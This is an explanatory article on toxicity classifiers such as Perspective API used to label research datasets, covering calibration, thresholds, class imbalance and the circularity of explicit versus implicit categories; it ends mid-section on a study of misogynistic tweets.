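# Toxicity classifiers as dataset labellers: Perspective API, its biases and the problem of circular labels

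## What a toxicity classifier is and what its score means

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that gives a text a score, usually between 0 and 1, estimating how likely people are to find it rude or abusive. To build a classifier, engineers have raters read a large set of comments and mark the ones they consider toxic, then train a model to predict those marks from the words alone. The trained model can score comments that no rater has seen. News sites and forums use these scores to decide which comments a moderator should look at first. Researchers also use them to label every text in a collection of millions, and then treat the labels as data about the texts.

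Perspective API became the standard classifier for this work. It is a free web service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017 and will close at the end of 2026. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) collected 241 papers that use or study it. Perspective was one of the systems tested in 83 of them. Another 50 used it to measure how people talk online, 29 to filter training text for language models, and 61 to evaluate language models. These last three groups, 140 papers in all, use Perspective as a measuring instrument, so their findings depend on what its scores mean.

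### How Jigsaw built Perspective

According to Rieder and Skop's *The fabrics of machine moderation* (2021), the project began when Jigsaw staff met women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. Jigsaw concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations. For training data, it gathered comments from several sources, including the talk pages where Wikipedia editors argue about articles, and paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Crowdflower to rate them on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into a single label.

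Accounts of the procedure differ a little. ModsysML's *Google* page, a software vendor's copy of Jigsaw's developer notes, gives the number of raters as three to ten and defines the label as the share of them who tagged the comment as toxic. If six out of ten raters tag a comment, its label is 0.6. Engineers call labels "ground truth" when they treat them as correct for training or testing a model. The term can mislead, because these labels summarise what paid raters thought of a comment they read out of context.

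The raters also answered yes-or-no questions about other properties of each comment, and Jigsaw trained further models on the answers. Besides toxicity, Perspective therefore scores severe toxicity (very hateful or aggressive comments), insult, profanity, threat, sexually explicit content, and identity attack (hateful comments about someone's identity). A separate, experimental set of attributes is based on 16 million moderated comments from the *New York Times*, and names such as "incoherent", "unsubstantial" and "likely to reject" reflect how the newspaper moderates comments. Most later research uses only the toxicity score.

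The early work used word counts and ignored word order. The first production model represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways, and passed the sequence to a convolutional neural network, which detects short patterns of neighbouring words. Each language had its own model. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the replacement, a single transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) for all languages. It reads raw bytes instead of using a fixed vocabulary and learns how to group them, which helps with misspellings, emoji and comments that switch language halfway. Jigsaw trained it on 38 million human-labelled records, most of them English, from comments clients had sent to Perspective.

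The switch was gradual. In December 2021 the transformer went live only for ten new languages, while English and the other older languages kept their existing models for the time being. Jigsaw later described the transformer on its *Research* page simply as the model that Perspective uses. After the change in architecture, Perspective still scored a text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. It also still processed only the first 501 characters, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say the published documentation left out. Anyone who submitted a long document in one request therefore got a score for only its opening.

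### The definition and the raters' instructions

In Jigsaw's public definition, from *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make someone leave a discussion.

The raters' instructions, which Rieder and Skop reproduce, described a comment that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion", so meeting either condition was enough for a comment to count as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the model therefore learned from labels that do not match the definition its users read.

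The comment "Damn, I made a stupid mistake in that table" is faintly rude but will not drive anyone away, so it does not meet the public definition of toxicity. A rater who follows the instructions may still mark it as toxic. The score therefore covers more text than the definition suggests, probably including harmless swearing.

The condition about leaving has a further problem, because the raters guessed whether a comment would make people leave and nobody observed whether anyone did. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. They also cite work on Twitter in which toxic conversations had larger and deeper reply trees than other conversations. Toxic comments repel some readers and hold others, and perhaps do both to the same readers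 on different days. The raters' judgements still have value as a record of what people find rude, but this evidence weakens the claim that a high score identifies comments that drive people out of a discussion.

Social scientists would call this a doubt about construct validity, which is how well a measurement captures the concept its users say it measures. A classifier can reproduce its raters' labels almost perfectly and still have poor construct validity if the labels don't capture the concept.

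### Other classifiers

Different classifiers may measure the same concept of toxicity. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, is a set of downloadable models from the company Unitary. Unitary trained them on data from three public competitions organised by Jigsaw, which included about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia talk pages and about two million from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. Detoxify's scores therefore reflect Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and the judgements of its raters, so a match between Detoxify's and Perspective's scores for a text is only weak evidence that either is right.

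OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free web service like Perspective. It sorts text into thirteen fixed categories, and OpenAI can replace the model behind it without changing the name that developers call. Guard models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, are language models with public weights, and the user supplies a written policy that defines what counts as harmful. This lets researchers state their definition openly, but two studies that use the same guard model may have measured different things. Hartmann and colleagues complain that researchers track prompt versions no better than they tracked model versions.

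### Measuring a classifier against human labels

To turn a score into a category, a researcher picks a threshold, for example 0.5 or 0.7, and counts every text above it as toxic. Human labels for the same texts then make it possible to check the result. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly toxic, and recall is the share of truly toxic texts that the classifier flags, where "truly" means "according to the ground truth". A higher threshold usually improves precision and always costs some recall or leaves it unchanged. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

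$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

It stays low if either of the two is low.

A classifier's precision depends heavily on how common toxic texts are. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of non-toxic ones. On a test set that is half toxic, its precision is about 98%. On a corpus where 2% of texts are toxic, the same classifier at the same threshold has a precision of about 45%, because there are far more non-toxic texts for it to flag by mistake. The lower precision also lowers its F1 score.

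### Toxicity, hate speech and incivility

Hate speech attacks people over a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity, and it can be written in polite sentences. Incivility, in political science, is roughly a breach of the norms of respectful public debate. "Shut up, you idiot" is toxic and uncivil but is not hate speech. A senator who calmly calls a colleague a traitor is uncivil, but might use no words that a toxicity classifier has learned to associate with abuse.

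*Incivility or Invalidity?* (2025), by Bryan Gervais, Connor Dye and Amber Chin, tested how much the difference matters by comparing Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human coders' judgements of political incivility. Hartmann and colleagues report that F1 never rose above 0.33 at any threshold, which is very low. If a fifth of a set of tweets were uncivil, a rule that flagged every tweet would also score 0.33, with a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1.

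The finding is strong evidence against using Perspective to measure incivility in Congress, but much weaker evidence about whether Perspective detects toxicity, because the coders were looking for something else. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, had people annotate a news corpus for civility and also found Perspective inadequate for analysing it. Perspective did well on a task closer to its training. Its developers entered it, without extra training, in a 2019 competition on detecting offensive language, where it came 12th out of 103 submissions with an F1 of 0.79.

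Partly because of that competition result, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020) chose Perspective to study another problem, that human-labelled datasets do not agree on their terms either. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* compares six public English datasets, several of which define hate speech differently. In Waseem and Hovy's Twitter dataset, using a sexist or racial slur is enough for a tweet to count as hate speech. Davidson and colleagues, also using tweets, required an expression of hatred or an intent to demean, and deliberately left out some uses of highly offensive words. A tweet in which friends use a slur for each other could be hate speech in the first dataset and only offensive in the second.

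Fortuna and colleagues looked for such differences in the texts themselves. They represented each message as a point in a space, with similarly worded messages close together, then averaged the points in each category and measured the distances between the averages. Sexism in the Waseem dataset was closer to the general "toxic" category in Jigsaw's Wikipedia data than to misogyny in another Twitter dataset, although by definition sexism and misogyny should be close. Jigsaw's "identity hate" was closer to Jigsaw's own insults and obscenities than to the hate speech in other datasets. This may be partly because Wikipedia editors write differently from Twitter users. In the Jigsaw data, obscenity and insult were also meant to be subtypes of toxicity, yet 317 comments were labelled "obscene" but not "toxic", and 301 were labelled "insult" but not "toxic".

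They then tested how well Perspective's toxicity score separated each category from harmless messages. It did best on general toxicity and offensiveness and worst on threats, severe toxicity, racism and aggression. For hate speech, F1 was highest on the Davidson dataset, lower on a dataset about immigrants and women, and lowest on Jigsaw's own data.

Fortuna and colleagues take this as a sign that each dataset has its own version of hate speech. They also warn that class balance affects the results, and the effect is large. Only 17% of the Davidson messages are neutral, so a rule that flags everything as toxic would reach an F1 of about 0.91. In Jigsaw's data, where about 10% of comments carry any of the negative labels, the same rule would reach about 0.18. The F1 comparison therefore reflects differences in both definition and class balance. The written definitions and the distances between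 categories are better evidence that the datasets use one name for several concepts.

### What a score of 0.7 means

Jigsaw's documentation describes Perspective's toxicity score as the probability that a reader would perceive a comment as toxic. In an example from Jigsaw, quoted in a GitHub question to the developers of Detoxify, "You are an idiot" might score 0.8, meaning that eight in ten people would find it toxic. On this account the score does not measure severity, so a mild insult that everyone recognises as toxic should score higher than a vicious remark that readers disagree about.

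Papers that read 0.7 as "seven people in ten" are therefore following the documentation, and their reading fits how Jigsaw made the labels. If each label is the share of raters who objected, a model that predicts labels well predicts that share. RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 dataset for testing language models, treats the score as a calibrated probability, meaning that it matches the observed frequency, so 70% of all texts that score 0.7 are toxic. Johannes Welbl and colleagues did the same in a 2021 study of how to make language models less toxic.

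Hartmann and colleagues call the score uncalibrated. They cite a 2017 release note in which Jigsaw said it normalises scores against a dataset that is half toxic and half non-toxic. Very few real collections of text have that balance. The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because calibration is always relative to a population of texts. A score can be well calibrated on the half-toxic dataset and far off on Wikipedia or Twitter.

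How far off is a matter of arithmetic. On the half-toxic set, a score of $s$ means that the odds of toxicity are $s$ to $1-s$. Since the two classes are equally large there, these odds are also the ratio between how often toxic texts receive that score and how often non-toxic texts do. In a corpus where a share $p$ of texts is toxic, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by $p/(1-p)$. Converting back to a probability gives

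$$P(\text{toxic} \mid s) = \frac{sp}{sp + (1-s)(1-p)}$$

With $s = 0.7$ and $p = 0.02$, the top of the fraction is 0.014 and the bottom is 0.014 + 0.294, so the probability is about 4.5%. The same sum for other scores and corpora:

| Score | Half of texts toxic | 10% toxic | 2% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 21% | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 68% | 28% |

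These figures apply to texts with exactly the score in the left-hand column. A category of everything above 0.7 also includes texts that score 0.95 or 0.99, so its precision will be higher than 4.5%, by an amount that depends on the distribution of scores. For the "seven people in ten" reading, one can run the same calculation on individual votes, with $p$ as the share of all votes for "toxic".

The formula makes the strong assumption that toxic texts receive high and low scores in the same proportions in the new corpus as in the half-toxic set, and that the same holds for non-toxic texts. Only the mix of toxic and non-toxic texts may differ. The assumption fails if abuse is more veiled, or ordinary users swear more, on one platform than on another. It can also fail between languages. Nogara (2023) found that Perspective scores German texts higher than texts in any other language, regardless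 of content, in a comparison that included random Wikipedia summaries. The release note also predates the multilingual model. The 4.5% therefore best illustrates how much the mix of texts can matter, and nobody should use the formula to correct a published figure without checking it against human labels.

The "seven people in ten" reading also depends on who is asked. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*) surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and the message board 4chan. Young adults, LGBTQ+ participants and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. A score that exactly matched the votes of Jigsaw's raters could therefore be wrong for another group, even on a set of texts that is half toxic.

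Scores are more reliable for ranking texts than for estimating the probability that a text is toxic. The formula always rises with $s$, so a change in the mix of texts alone does not change their order. Lees and colleagues tested Perspective's ranking on human-labelled English comments from its own traffic. Given a random toxic comment and a random non-toxic one, the older model scored the toxic one higher about 97% of the time, and the new transformer did so about 98% of the time. Those numbers are compatible with almost any relation between the score and the actual probability of toxicity. A researcher who wants to say that texts above 0.7 are mostly toxic needs human labels for a sample of those texts.

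## How scores become dataset categories

A classifier returns a number, but most datasets need categories. Researchers can use the scores in three ways, and the classifier's errors affect the dataset differently in each. They can select texts by score, in which case the errors affect which texts the dataset contains. They can label each text by comparing its score with a threshold, which copies every error into the categories. They can also presume that low-scoring texts are harmless and have people read only the rest. Those readers can correct false alarms but will never see a toxic text that scored low.

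### Selecting and labelling: RealToxicityPrompts

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) contains about 100,000 sentence openings. A tester gives a language model an opening, lets it continue, and checks whether the continuation is toxic. The sentences come from the OpenWebText Corpus, about 8 million English web documents that Reddit users had linked to. Perspective gave only 2.1% of these documents a score of 0.5 or more, so a random sample would have contained few toxic sentences.

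RealToxicityPrompts split documents into sentences, dropped any shorter than 64 or longer than 1,024 characters, and scored the rest with Perspective. It then divided the scale from 0 to 1 into four equal bands and drew 25,000 sentences from each.

Gehman and colleagues split each scored sentence in half by word count, called the first half the prompt and the second half the continuation, and scored each half separately. They labelled prompts that scored above 0.5 "toxic" and the rest "non-toxic". After they removed non-English and overlong text, the dataset held 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones.

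Half of the selected sentences scored at least 0.5 when whole, but only 22% of the prompts did. At least 27,000 prompts in the "non-toxic" category, more than a third of it, must therefore come from sentences that Perspective rated toxic. Gehman and colleagues found a slight negative correlation (−0.08) between the scores of the two halves and concluded that usually only one of them is toxic. Because so many of its texts are the first half of a toxic sentence, the category is a poor sample of ordinary harmless English, even though "non-toxic" may well be the right label for the opening words alone.

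Selection by score also favours the kinds of toxicity that Perspective recognises. Suppose a corpus has 9 million sentences in the lowest band and 50,000 in the highest. If a researcher draws 25,000 from each, a sentence has a 1 in 2 chance of entering the dataset if it is in the highest band and a 1 in 360 chance if it is in the lowest. An openly abusive sentence that scores 0.9 is then 180 times as likely to be selected as a politely worded racist one that scores 0.1. Even if people later relabelled the whole dataset, they would find few politely worded racist sentences and might wrongly conclude that Perspective seldom misses them.

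Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective by hand. Three of them judged 100 documents from OpenWebText and 100 texts written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Their judgements agreed with Perspective's on 88% of the OpenWebText documents and 80% of the GPT-2 texts, and the correlations with its score were 0.83 and 0.65 respectively. With samples this small, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly six to eight points, so the gap between them could be chance. The gap between the correlations is probably too large to be chance, which suggests that the score is a poorer guide to machine-written text.

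The check gives weaker support to the dataset's labels because it did not cover the prompts. Every OpenWebText document is longer than 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the average prompt has about 12. Half a sentence gives both a reader and a classifier much less information for judging toxicity.

### Presuming low-scoring texts harmless: ToxicChat

ToxicChat contains about 10,000 messages that people typed to Vicuna, an open chatbot, in spring 2023. Its main labellers, four researchers, used Perspective to decide which messages they could skip. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) first labelled 720 messages by hand and compared the labels with classifier scores. They found no threshold that separated toxic from harmless messages well, but messages with very low scores were nearly always harmless. If they tolerated a 1% error rate in each range of scores, they could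 leave 61% of messages to Perspective, compared with 40% to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, so they chose Perspective. The resulting threshold was $10^{-1.43}$, or about 0.037, and one of the 48 toxic messages in the trial scored below it.

In the first round of collection, 4,668 of 7,599 messages scored below the threshold, and Lin and colleagues recorded them as non-toxic without annotating them. They annotated the other 2,931 and later labelled 2,756 more to enlarge the test set. In a blog post about the release, they report that humans annotated 5,634 of the 10,166 messages. The other 4,532, almost half of the dataset, were labelled non-toxic because of a low Perspective score.

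The trial suggests that about ten of the 4,668 messages are toxic and therefore mislabelled. This estimate rests on a single miss, however, and the true number could be as high as 60. The estimate is probably also too low, because Lin and colleagues chose the threshold using the same 720 messages.

Even 60 errors would be only about 1% of the presumed labels, but losing those messages matters more for the toxic category, which has only about 720. The missing messages are also likely to be toxic in intent but mild in wording. One of Lin and colleagues' examples of toxicity without toxic words is a polite request to rank races by IQ.

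Lin and colleagues tested classifiers only on the messages that people had annotated, which kept the presumed labels out of the results. At 0.7, a standard threshold, Perspective had a precision of 91% and a recall of 2.7%, so it missed almost all the toxic messages. Yet its scores had safely set aside 60% of the messages earlier. Both results make sense if toxic messages to a chatbot usually score higher than harmless ones but still fall between 0.037 and 0.7. Perspective learned from comments, and a threshold that suits comments may not suit requests to a chatbot.

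### Chat logs with machine-made tags

Two of the largest public collections of chatbot conversations are too big for people to label, so classifiers supplied the safety tags. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a set of one million conversations with 25 language models, with the output of OpenAI's moderation endpoint attached to every message. They count a conversation as unsafe if the endpoint flags any message in it, which gives 54,427 unsafe conversations, about 5% of the total.

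This rule makes long conversations more likely to count as unsafe. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent. A harmless conversation of four messages then has an 8% chance of an unsafe tag, and one of 20 messages has a 33% chance.

Zheng and colleagues were more worried about misses. They read a sample of conversations and found many potentially harmful ones that the endpoint had not flagged. They built a hand-labelled test set of 110 messages, most of them toxic messages that the endpoint had missed. The next version of the endpoint reached an F1 of only 0.36 on this set, against 0.71 for GPT-4. Because the set consists mostly of known misses, these scores indicate little about how the newer version does on ordinary messages, but they do show that the update left many of the old errors in place.

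Researchers still use these tags. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) relies on them to compare chatbots across 777,453 English conversations, though it would be unfair to judge the paper by its tags alone.

It argues that the comparison is fair because one classifier tagged every conversation. This rules out bias from using a different classifier for each chatbot, but the classifier can still make more mistakes with one chatbot's style of writing than with another's.

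For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million conversations by offering people free access to ChatGPT. They classified the messages with both OpenAI's endpoint and Detoxify, the open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data. For Detoxify they used a threshold of 0.1, which they explain only as "based on initial experiments".

| Share of messages flagged | User messages | Chatbot messages |
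|---|---|---|
| By Detoxify | 8.12% | 3.91% |
| By OpenAI's endpoint | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| By at least one | 10.46% | 6.58% |
| By both | 3.73% | 2.50% |

The two classifiers gave the same label to 93% of user messages. They would have matched on 87% if each had flagged messages at random at its actual rate, because both flag few messages. Of the user messages that at least one classifier flagged, both flagged only 36%.

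Zhao and colleagues found that most of the messages that only one classifier had flagged were truly toxic, and concluded that using several classifiers improves recall. Each classifier therefore misses many toxic messages on its own. If every flag were correct and no toxic message escaped both classifiers, Detoxify would have found 78% of the toxic user messages and OpenAI's endpoint 58%.

The classifiers probably disagree in part because they measure different concepts. Sexual content makes up 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's endpoint flagged, and a sexual story need not be rude or disrespectful to anyone. Shared training data also affects agreement. On a set of tweets, *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.85 between the scores of Perspective and Detoxify, but only 0.72 between Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint.

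*ShareChat* (2025), a later collection of chatbot conversations, used WildChat's Detoxify threshold of 0.1, which Zhao and colleagues had chosen from initial experiments that did not include ShareChat's conversations. The two classifiers again gave clearly different toxicity rates.

### How researchers choose a threshold

Researchers commonly borrow thresholds for turning Perspective scores into categories. Hartmann and colleagues report in their survey that researchers often used an ad hoc threshold such as 0.7, and often did not report which threshold they had used. The survey counted 140 papers that use Perspective as a measuring instrument, which is probably an undercount because the full text of 57 candidate papers was unavailable. It does not show how many of the 140 released their categories as datasets.

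Researchers who report a threshold often cite someone else's advice for it. Lin and colleagues took 0.7 from Perspective's website. *The Constant in HATE* (Tufa, Markov and Vossen, 2024) cites Perspective's documentation for its threshold of 0.75. Jigsaw's developer notes suggest 0.7 or 0.9 as thresholds for social scientists studying harassment to experiment with.

In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) used a threshold of 0.5, "following prior work", to study replies on a Reddit forum about stalking. They report that over 20% of victims' questions received at least one toxic comment. Like the unsafe tags on long conversations, this figure is sensitive to false alarms because one flagged comment is enough. The threads averaged about seven comments. If Perspective wrongly flagged 2% of harmless comments, a thread of seven harmless comments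 would have a 13% chance of having at least one flagged as toxic.

Tufa and colleagues show why a borrowed threshold needs checking. They wanted to find toxic threads among 1.5 million Reddit comments in six languages, and had native speakers label a sample of 1,505 comments, of which 190 were toxic. At a threshold of 0.75, Perspective had a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.08, so it flagged roughly 43 comments and was right about 15. These scores are low partly because their definition of toxicity also covered propaganda and cyberbullying. Still, a "toxic" category made this way would have left out 92% of the comments they were looking for. They instead chose a list of offensive and negative words, which had a recall of 0.53 and a precision of 0.17.

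Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021), in *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, used human labels to set the threshold for labelling 58.5 million tweets. They drew 3,000 tweets at random from part of the collection and checked that the sample's scores were distributed like those of the whole. Three crowdworkers judged each tweet using Perspective's definition of toxicity, and the majority judgment served as the ground truth. The threshold that best balanced precision and recall on 600 of these tweets was 0.531. They kept the other 2,400 for testing.

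On the test tweets, Perspective's accuracy was 0.82 and its F1 was 0.63. These figures imply that, of every 100 tweets, Perspective correctly flagged about 15 and misclassified about 18. Some of these errors stem from unreliable ground-truth labels, because the crowdworkers often disagreed. On tweets where all three agreed, F1 rose to 0.73.

The tuned threshold is so close to 0.5 that tuning hardly mattered. The labels were still useful because they let Saveski and colleagues report an error rate. They also repeated their analyses at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7 and found the same patterns. This is good support for claims about how toxicity relates to something else, such as the shape of a conversation, but not for claims about how much toxicity there is, since the measured amount changes with the threshold.

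The same method works for newer labellers. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) uses language models to rate comments on a toxicity scale, then picks the cut-off with the best chance-corrected agreement with human labels on a development set.

### What a category contains when toxicity is rare

The classifier from the earlier example finds 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If it sorts 10,000 texts, of which 200 are toxic, its "toxic" category holds 160 toxic texts and 196 harmless ones, so more than half of the category is mislabelled.

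A higher threshold would help, at a price. Suppose it cuts recall to 60% and false alarms to 0.5%:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts in the "toxic" category | 160 | 120 |
| Harmless texts in the "toxic" category | 196 | 49 |
| Precision | 45% | 71% |
| Toxic texts in the "non-toxic" category | 40 | 80 |
| Apparent share of toxic texts | 3.6% | 1.7% |

The true share is 2%, so the lower threshold overstates it and the higher one understates it. The "non-toxic" category looks accurate at both thresholds because less than 1% of its texts are mislabelled, but at the higher threshold it contains 40% of all the toxic texts.

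At the lower threshold, the classifier labels about 97.6% of the texts correctly, but a rule that called every text harmless would be correct for about 98%. A dataset's builders can therefore report excellent agreement with human labels on a random sample even when most of the texts in their "toxic" category are mislabelled. To detect this, they need people to read a sample from the category itself.

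Raising the threshold helps less if the false alarms also have high scores. *HateDay* (2024) tested hate speech detection on tweets representative of a single day on Twitter. Where offensive but non-hateful tweets were more common relative to hate speech, they made up more of the highest-scoring tweets and lowered precision.

Selecting texts by score does not solve the problem either. RealToxicityPrompts has as many sentences scoring above 0.5 as below, but this does not ensure that half of them are toxic. Drawing more sentences with a score of 0.8 does not change what share of sentences with that score are toxic. That share depends on the web text they came from, where high scores are rare. The correlation of 0.83 in Gehman and colleagues' hand check suggests that precision on web text is better than in the worked example, provided that the 100 documents included enough high-scoring ones.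 Their account does not say how they chose the documents.

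## Explicit and implicit toxicity as categories

Many datasets divide toxic texts into explicit and implicit ones. Toxicity is explicit if the text uses openly abusive words or statements, and implicit if readers have to infer it, for example from a stereotype, irony or coded language. Papers that use this division often report that classifiers catch explicit toxicity and miss implicit toxicity. That can be a real finding or just a restatement of how the dataset was built, depending on how the implicit texts were identified.

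### Three meanings of "explicit"

Some researchers go by vocabulary: a text is explicit if it contains a word from a list of slurs and swearwords. Others go by meaning, and call a text explicit if it states its hostility openly instead of leaving readers to work it out. Still others go by a classifier's score, and treat the texts that score high as the explicit ones. (Perspective's "sexually explicit" attribute uses the word in a fourth sense, for sexual content, hostile or not.)

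A threat full of slurs is explicit on all three tests. Harder cases separate them:

| Text | Contains abusive words | States hostility openly | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends swearing at each other in fun | Yes | No | Probably |
| A victim quoting the slur a stranger used | Yes | No | Probably |
| A racist joke without slurs | No | No | Probably not |
| A polite call to exclude a group | No | Yes | Uncertain |

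The last column is a guess about classifiers like Perspective, which were trained on comments that raters read out of context. Such systems are known to have difficulty with friendly swearing and quoted slurs. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, notes that explicit vocabulary does not always express hate, and lists reclaimed slurs and counter-speech among the confusing cases.

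In *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity*, Han and Tsvetkov (2020) report that Perspective gave a score of only 0.1 to a racist joke whose point is that a bench can support a family and an African cannot.

The mismatch between vocabulary and meaning is clearest in polite calls to exclude a group. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) uses the sentence "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" as an example of implicit hate. The sentence contains no abusive words, but its author states the demand outright, so readers don't have to infer it.

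The claim that classifiers miss implicit toxicity therefore has three versions. If "implicit" means "without abusive words", the claim is that classifiers rely too much on vocabulary. If it means "left for the reader to infer", the claim is that classifiers are bad at inference. Experiments could refute either of these versions, but not the third, in which "implicit" means "low-scoring", because that category consists of the classifier's misses.

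### Sorting offensive posts by their Perspective score

Han and Tsvetkov wanted to help classifiers find "veiled toxicity", their term for offensive posts that look innocuous. They started with the Social Bias Inference Corpus, about 45,000 social media posts that crowdworkers had rated for offensiveness. They kept the posts that most raters found offensive and that targeted a social group.

They then used Perspective to divide the offensive posts. Ten thousand random Reddit posts had an average toxicity score of about 0.17, so for the veiled set they took the lowest-scoring offensive posts until their average reached 0.17. This gave them about 3,000 posts, all scoring below 0.5. For the overt set, they took about 3,000 offensive posts scoring above 0.8. They left out the posts in between. For comparison, they also collected posts that raters had found harmless, again with an average score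 of 0.17.

Next, Han and Tsvetkov trained a "student", a copy of the language model BERT, to imitate Perspective. Its training data presented 2,000 overt posts as toxic, and 8,000 harmless posts and 2,000 veiled ones as non-toxic, in line with Perspective's verdicts. They tested it on posts it had not seen, then changed some of the training labels and trained it again:

| Training labels | Veiled posts flagged | Overt posts flagged | Harmless posts left alone |
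|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective's verdicts | 1.2% | 97.2% | 99.6% |
| 2,000 suspect posts relabelled as toxic | 51.1% | 99.5% | 87.6% |
| Only the offensive posts among those 2,000 relabelled | 37.5% | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| All labels correct | 76.0% | 98.2% | 94.8% |

The contrast between 1.2% and 97.2% follows almost entirely from the definitions. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective would flag none of the veiled posts and all of the overt ones, because Han and Tsvetkov chose them that way. The student model's results show that it copied Perspective well, but not how often Perspective misses offensive posts or whether covert wording is the reason. Han and Tsvetkov nevertheless present the 1% in their introduction as a classifier's accuracy at detecting veiled toxicity.

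One small part of the result is empirical. The student model was given only the wording of the test posts, not their scores, yet it predicted Perspective's classifications almost perfectly. The division between the two sets must therefore follow something in the wording, though leaving out the posts with middling scores made it easier to learn.

The retraining results do not follow from the definitions. Han and Tsvetkov set aside 100 veiled posts as probes and calculated which training posts had done most to push the student towards the wrong verdict on them. Their best method compares gradients, which describe how each post would change the student's parameters during training. A training post counts as influential if that change would make the wrong verdict on a probe more likely. Of the 2,000 most influential posts with a non-toxic label, 961 were veiled offences, compared with about 400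 in a random selection.

Relabelling all 2,000 posts as toxic requires nobody to read them, and it raised recall on veiled posts to 51.1%. But it also trained the student on more than a thousand harmless posts labelled as toxic, and false alarms on harmless test posts rose from 0.4% to 12.4%. Where veiled toxicity is rare, most of the posts this student flags will be harmless. If 2% of posts are veiled offences and the rest resemble the harmless test posts, only about 8% of flagged posts will be offensive. Relabelling only the 961 posts that raters had marked as offensive kept false alarms at 2.4%, but recall reached just 37.5%.

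When every label was correct, the student detected 76% of the veiled posts. Veiled and harmless posts had the same average Perspective score, so the student must have used information in the text that the score does not capture. This is good evidence that the posts Perspective misses in this corpus are detectable in principle.

It is weaker evidence that the student learned to understand veiled hostility. ElSherief and colleagues note that 31% of the posts in the Social Bias Inference Corpus are questions that lead up to a mean joke. At least seven of the 20 sample posts that Han and Tsvetkov print are question-and-answer jokes, so the student may partly have learned to recognise the format.

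### Does a low score mean covert wording?

Han and Tsvetkov anticipated the objection that a post can score low without being covertly toxic. They write that Perspective might miss a post because it uses new slang or odd spelling, or because it comes from a forum unlike those Perspective was trained on. They reply that they found the selected posts covertly toxic when they read them, and they print the 20 randomly chosen samples so that readers can check.

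The samples mostly support the categories. A typical sample is a joke or remark whose insult depends on a pun or stereotype. But in one, a half-Mexican writer describes a bank teller's prejudice, which seems to be a complaint about discrimination rather than an instance of it. Among the low-scoring posts found in the search for influential examples, one contains a racial slur, and another is a sexually aggressive remark that Han and Tsvetkov themselves call overtly offensive.

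As in the bank story, human raters are sometimes wrong when they disagree with a classifier, so a category built from disagreements will contain a higher share of their mistakes. Suppose raters have wrongly marked 50 of 1,000 posts as offensive, and the classifier gives low scores to 90% of harmless posts and 15% of offensive ones. The low-scoring group will contain 45 harmless posts and about 143 offensive ones, so the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 24%. Han and Tsvetkov report that raters were not unanimous on 12.6% of the veiled posts that had more than one rating. They do not give the figure for the overt set, so it is hard to tell whether this happened in their data.

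Their reply also doesn't address whether many covert posts score high and end up in the overt set, which could happen even if nearly all low-scoring posts are covert. To find out, people have to judge the wording of posts across the whole range of scores.

### When people decide what is implicit

Strathern and Pfeffer (2022), in *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny*, separated explicit from implicit misogyny in tweets about the actress Amber Heard, who had accused her then-husband Johnny Depp of domestic violence. They collected about 267,000 tweets that mentioned her Twitter account and had two annotators code the 5,000 most retweeted. They counted four classes of misogyny as explicit, including personal insults and calls for punishment, and seven as implicit, including sarcasm, distrust and speculation about her credibility. A tweet with both kinds counted as explicit. The annotators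 agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.78 for explicit tweets and 0.74 for implicit ones.

Strathern and Pfeffer then scored the same tweets with Perspective:

| Human category | Share of tweets | Average toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit misogyny | 35.6% | 0.572 |
| Implicit misogyny | 30.3% | 0.493 |
| Neither | 34.1% | 0.193 |

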